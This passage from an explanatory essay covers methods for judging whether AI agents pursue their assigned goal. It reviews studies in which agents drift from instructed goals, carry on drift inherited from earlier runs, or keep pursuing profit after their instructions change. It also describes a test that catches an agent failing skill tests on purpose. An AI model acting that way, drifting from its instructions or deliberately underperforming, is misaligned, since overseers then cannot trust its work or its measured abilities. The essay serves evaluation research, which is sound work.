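To find out why, the team replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. The agents generally drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. The team then replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of such replies. Arike and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence that the agents were continuing the pattern in their history. If so, an agent that keeps its profitable stocks may be copying its past behaviour, as small models do when they repeat failed calls, rather than pursuing profit as a new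 goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced. These models kept almost perfectly to the goal for 30 steps, despite emails and news stories urging them to change course. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

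Most of the models that failed to switch back could still name the right goal. They put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget and the models had recovered fully in other settings. That recovery is reasonable evidence of ability, though testing the same sale with the same inherited portfolio would be better. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently only when the instructions said explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held, so its failure was due to the wording.

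The team also edited the agent's instructions after 15 steps of pursuing profit, changing the goal to reducing emissions without announcing it. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, but a version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models that failed had missed the change or ignored it. Asking a copy of the agent what its current instructions were would have helped settle this.

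### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent with another goal should tend to fail in the same way each time, while an agent with no stable goal may fail in many different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are by dividing them into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. Suppose an agent has to choose among five tools and picks the right one in 20% of runs. If it picks the same wrong tool in all the remaining runs, its error-incoherence, calculated with squared differences, is 0.2. If it spreads its errors evenly over the four wrong tools, its error-incoherence is 0.5.

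The team sampled answers from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually at least 30 times per question. On science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety, errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Harder questions take longer, which explains some of this. But longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones.

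Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They may be right about the overall pattern, but scattered errors are weak evidence that a particular agent has no goal. An agent that badly wants the figure but can't tell the five tools apart also gets 0.5. Perfectly consistent errors can also come from a rigid routine, without any goal.

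One of the team's experiments shows how limited ability can produce inconsistent failures. They trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As they made the networks larger, bias shrank much faster than variance, which means the networks learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

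### Four agents with the same score

In this invented example, four agents each have to find the sales figure after the database fails, and each reroutes to a second tool in 20 of 100 trials. Agent A can't use the second tool properly. Agent B usually overlooks the error message and finishes its report without the figure. Agent C keeps calling the database. Agent D passes every control.

The evaluator tests each agent 100 times on each of the five skills, and uses the conditions of the main test to check whether the agent notices the block. The ± values are 95% margins of error in percentage points.

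| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detours completed, out of 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Notices the block | 95 | 25 | 95 | 95 |
| Carries out the alternative | 25 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Each of the other three skills | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Predicted success | 20% ± 7 | 20% ± 7 | 77% ± 8 | 77% ± 8 |
| Shortfall | 0 ± 11 | 0 ± 11 | 57 ± 11 | 57 ± 11 |
| Detours completed when software blocks repeated calls | 20 | 23 | 74 | 22 |
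| Goes to the new system when the figure moves | 93 | 91 | 94 | 12 |

For agents A and B, the predicted success is 0.95⁴ × 0.25, or about 20%. For C and D it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The actual rate of 20% has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100), or 4 points, which gives a margin of about 8. The margin of a prediction depends on all five skills:

(relative standard error)² = sum of (1 − p) ÷ (n × p)

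Here p is the success rate for each skill and n is the number of trials. For agent A, the sum is 4 × 0.05 ÷ 95 + 0.75 ÷ 25, or 0.032. The relative error is therefore 18% of the prediction, or 3.6 points, and the margin is about 7 points. The combined margin for the shortfall is √(8² + 7²), or about 11 points.

Agents A and B do as well as their abilities predict, so their failures give no reason to doubt the goal. Some weak pursuit is still possible within the 11-point margin, so the last row adds a test in which the sales figures have moved to the finance system. The instructions include this change, and the evaluator has checked that all four agents can use the new system. A and B nearly always go there, which is positive evidence that the figure guides them.

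Agent C falls 57 points short of what its measured skills predict, so a lack of those skills can't explain its failures. When the software blocks repeated calls, C completes 74 detours, close to the predicted 77. It also follows the figure to the new system. So C has a goal, but it gets stuck repeating calls.

Agent D falls short by the same amount, but blocking repeated calls doesn't help it. When the figure moves to another system, D still opens the old database in 88 of 100 runs, although copies of D correctly say where the figure is when asked. The old and new systems take the same number of steps, so D isn't saving effort. It might be like the CoinRun agents and have the old database itself as its goal. To check, the evaluator gives the database a new name and a new place in the list of tools. D then finds it in only 9 of 100 runs, though it finds it easily when asked to.

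D's actions follow neither the figure nor the database, so it is the only one of the four whose results support "no stable goal", at least for this task. The evidence isn't conclusive, because D may lack an ability that nobody tested, such as acting on new information while busy with other work.

### Can a missing ability always excuse a failure?

Someone who thinks agent D has the goal can keep proposing abilities like this one, however many tests D passes.

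The best reply is to fix the rules before the main test. The evaluator writes down which abilities the detour needs, how to test each one, what counts as a pass, and what each explanation predicts. The evaluator also decides how many more abilities critics may propose after the main test, for example three. Each proposal must come with a test that the agent should fail if the proposal is right. If the agent passes every test, the evaluator stops and reports that none of the listed abilities explains the failure.

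Without a limit on the number of ability tests, an evaluator will eventually find an impairment by chance and can use it to excuse the agent's failure. If each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding an ability impaired, 20 tests have a 64% chance of finding at least one. The rules also keep an evaluator who hopes to show that the agent has no goal from adding distractions until it fails.

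Manusky and colleagues set similar rules, under which they would exclude any mouse that failed to learn the lever within 14 days, needed more than seven days of retraining, or had a loose head attachment. They left out only one mouse during training and another from a single test, so there is little reason to suspect them of dropping animals that gave awkward results.

Fixed rules can't decide between two explanations that predict the same result in every planned test. Schulz and Scheuber give an example from research on learned helplessness. Dogs that had received shocks they couldn't escape later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, psychologists thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. Another explanation is that passivity might be the default response to long stress, which animals suppress once they learn that they have control. Both explanations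 fitted every experiment on behaviour. Researchers then silenced a brain region in rats while the rats were ending the shocks. The next day, these rats were as passive as ones that had never had control, as the second explanation predicted. Before running more trials, an evaluator should likewise look for a test for which the remaining explanations predict different results.

An agent may fail a skill test on purpose, and a test with two possible answers per question can sometimes detect this. Clinical neuropsychologists use memory tests of this kind because a score far below chance is hard to get without knowing which answers are right. If an agent has to pick the right tool from two options 50 times, guessing gives about 25 correct choices, and 15 or fewer would happen by luck only about 0.3% of the time. An agent with such a low score probably knows the right answers and is avoiding them,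 unless it misread the question. The test would miss an agent that deliberately scores near chance.

A list fixed in advance can still leave out the ability that matters. The conclusion will then be wrong, but a later experiment can correct it, because the evaluator has said exactly which abilities the tests covered.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour would not identify its goal without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions:

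p(R) = π

Here π is the agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation. Different pairs of p and R can produce exactly the same policy. An agent that keeps calling a broken database might:

- want the figure and plan badly
- want to call the database and plan perfectly
- want to avoid calling the database and always do the opposite of what it wants
- want nothing and act this way regardless

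Any goal fits any behaviour if the planner ignores the goal and always produces that behaviour. Observing the agent in more situations doesn't remove this problem.

Simplicity may not identify the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the last three explanations are about as simple as an explanation of the policy can be, because they need little beyond a description of what the agent does. The first also has to specify what the agent wants and exactly how its planning goes wrong. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original, with the opposite goal. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest, because how simple an explanation is depends partly on the language used to write it down.

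This result also applies to capability controls, because a skill test only adds more behaviour. The controls help if the evaluator assumes that the agent uses the same skills in both tests and tries hard enough in the small one. These assumptions are reasonable, and people make similar ones whenever they judge that someone wanted to do something but did it badly. The evaluator should still state them.

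Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that observers may be unable to predict what an agent will do in a changed environment, even if it understands its familiar environment perfectly and always chooses what it thinks is best. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and observers know how each one turns out for patients with high and low blood pressure. Then every patient starts taking a separate drug that fixes blood pressure at the high value. Only 40% of the earlier patients had high blood pressure naturally, and the records don't show how the rest would have responded to the treatments if theirs had been high. The AI might believe that the second treatment's success rate is anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than the first's to 80 points higher, so observers can't predict which treatment it will choose.

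The range is wider if the AI's own goal only resembles the intended one. If that goal is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the patient does well, the possible difference runs from 64 points lower to 82 points higher. If observers know nothing about how the two goals are related, past behaviour doesn't narrow the range at all.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that if an agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, observers can't use its past behaviour to rule out any decision it might make after the change. An evaluator who moves a goal therefore has good reason to tell the agent exactly what has moved. If the instructions say only that "some systems have changed", even an ideal agent might reasonably go back to the old database. Observing an agent in several related environments narrows the range of beliefs it might hold, so it is better to move the goal in a few different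 ways than to repeat one move many times.

Evidence from inside an agent can show what its behaviour does not, as it did with the rats and the overtrained mice. Researchers can do something similar with a language model by changing its internal activity, but they still have to decide what that activity represents. Deciding what the activity represented was a problem with the maps decoded from a model in a maze.

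### A checklist for other people's claims

A reader who comes across the claim that an AI agent lacks a goal, or doesn't care about its task, can ask:

1. Did the agent usually succeed with the route open, and did the blocked version leave a permitted way round?
2. Did the evaluators test each ability the detour needs, including noticing the obstacle through the same harness?
3. What success rate did those abilities predict, and is the shortfall larger than the sampling error?
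4. Did they count runs that looped or reached the step limit, and try breaking the loops?
5. Did they move, swap or devalue the goal, and compare the result with an agent that ignores it?
6. Did they check whether the agent was pursuing something else?
7. Did they choose the controls, predictions and stopping rule before they saw the results?
8. Does the claim cover only the tasks and settings they tested?
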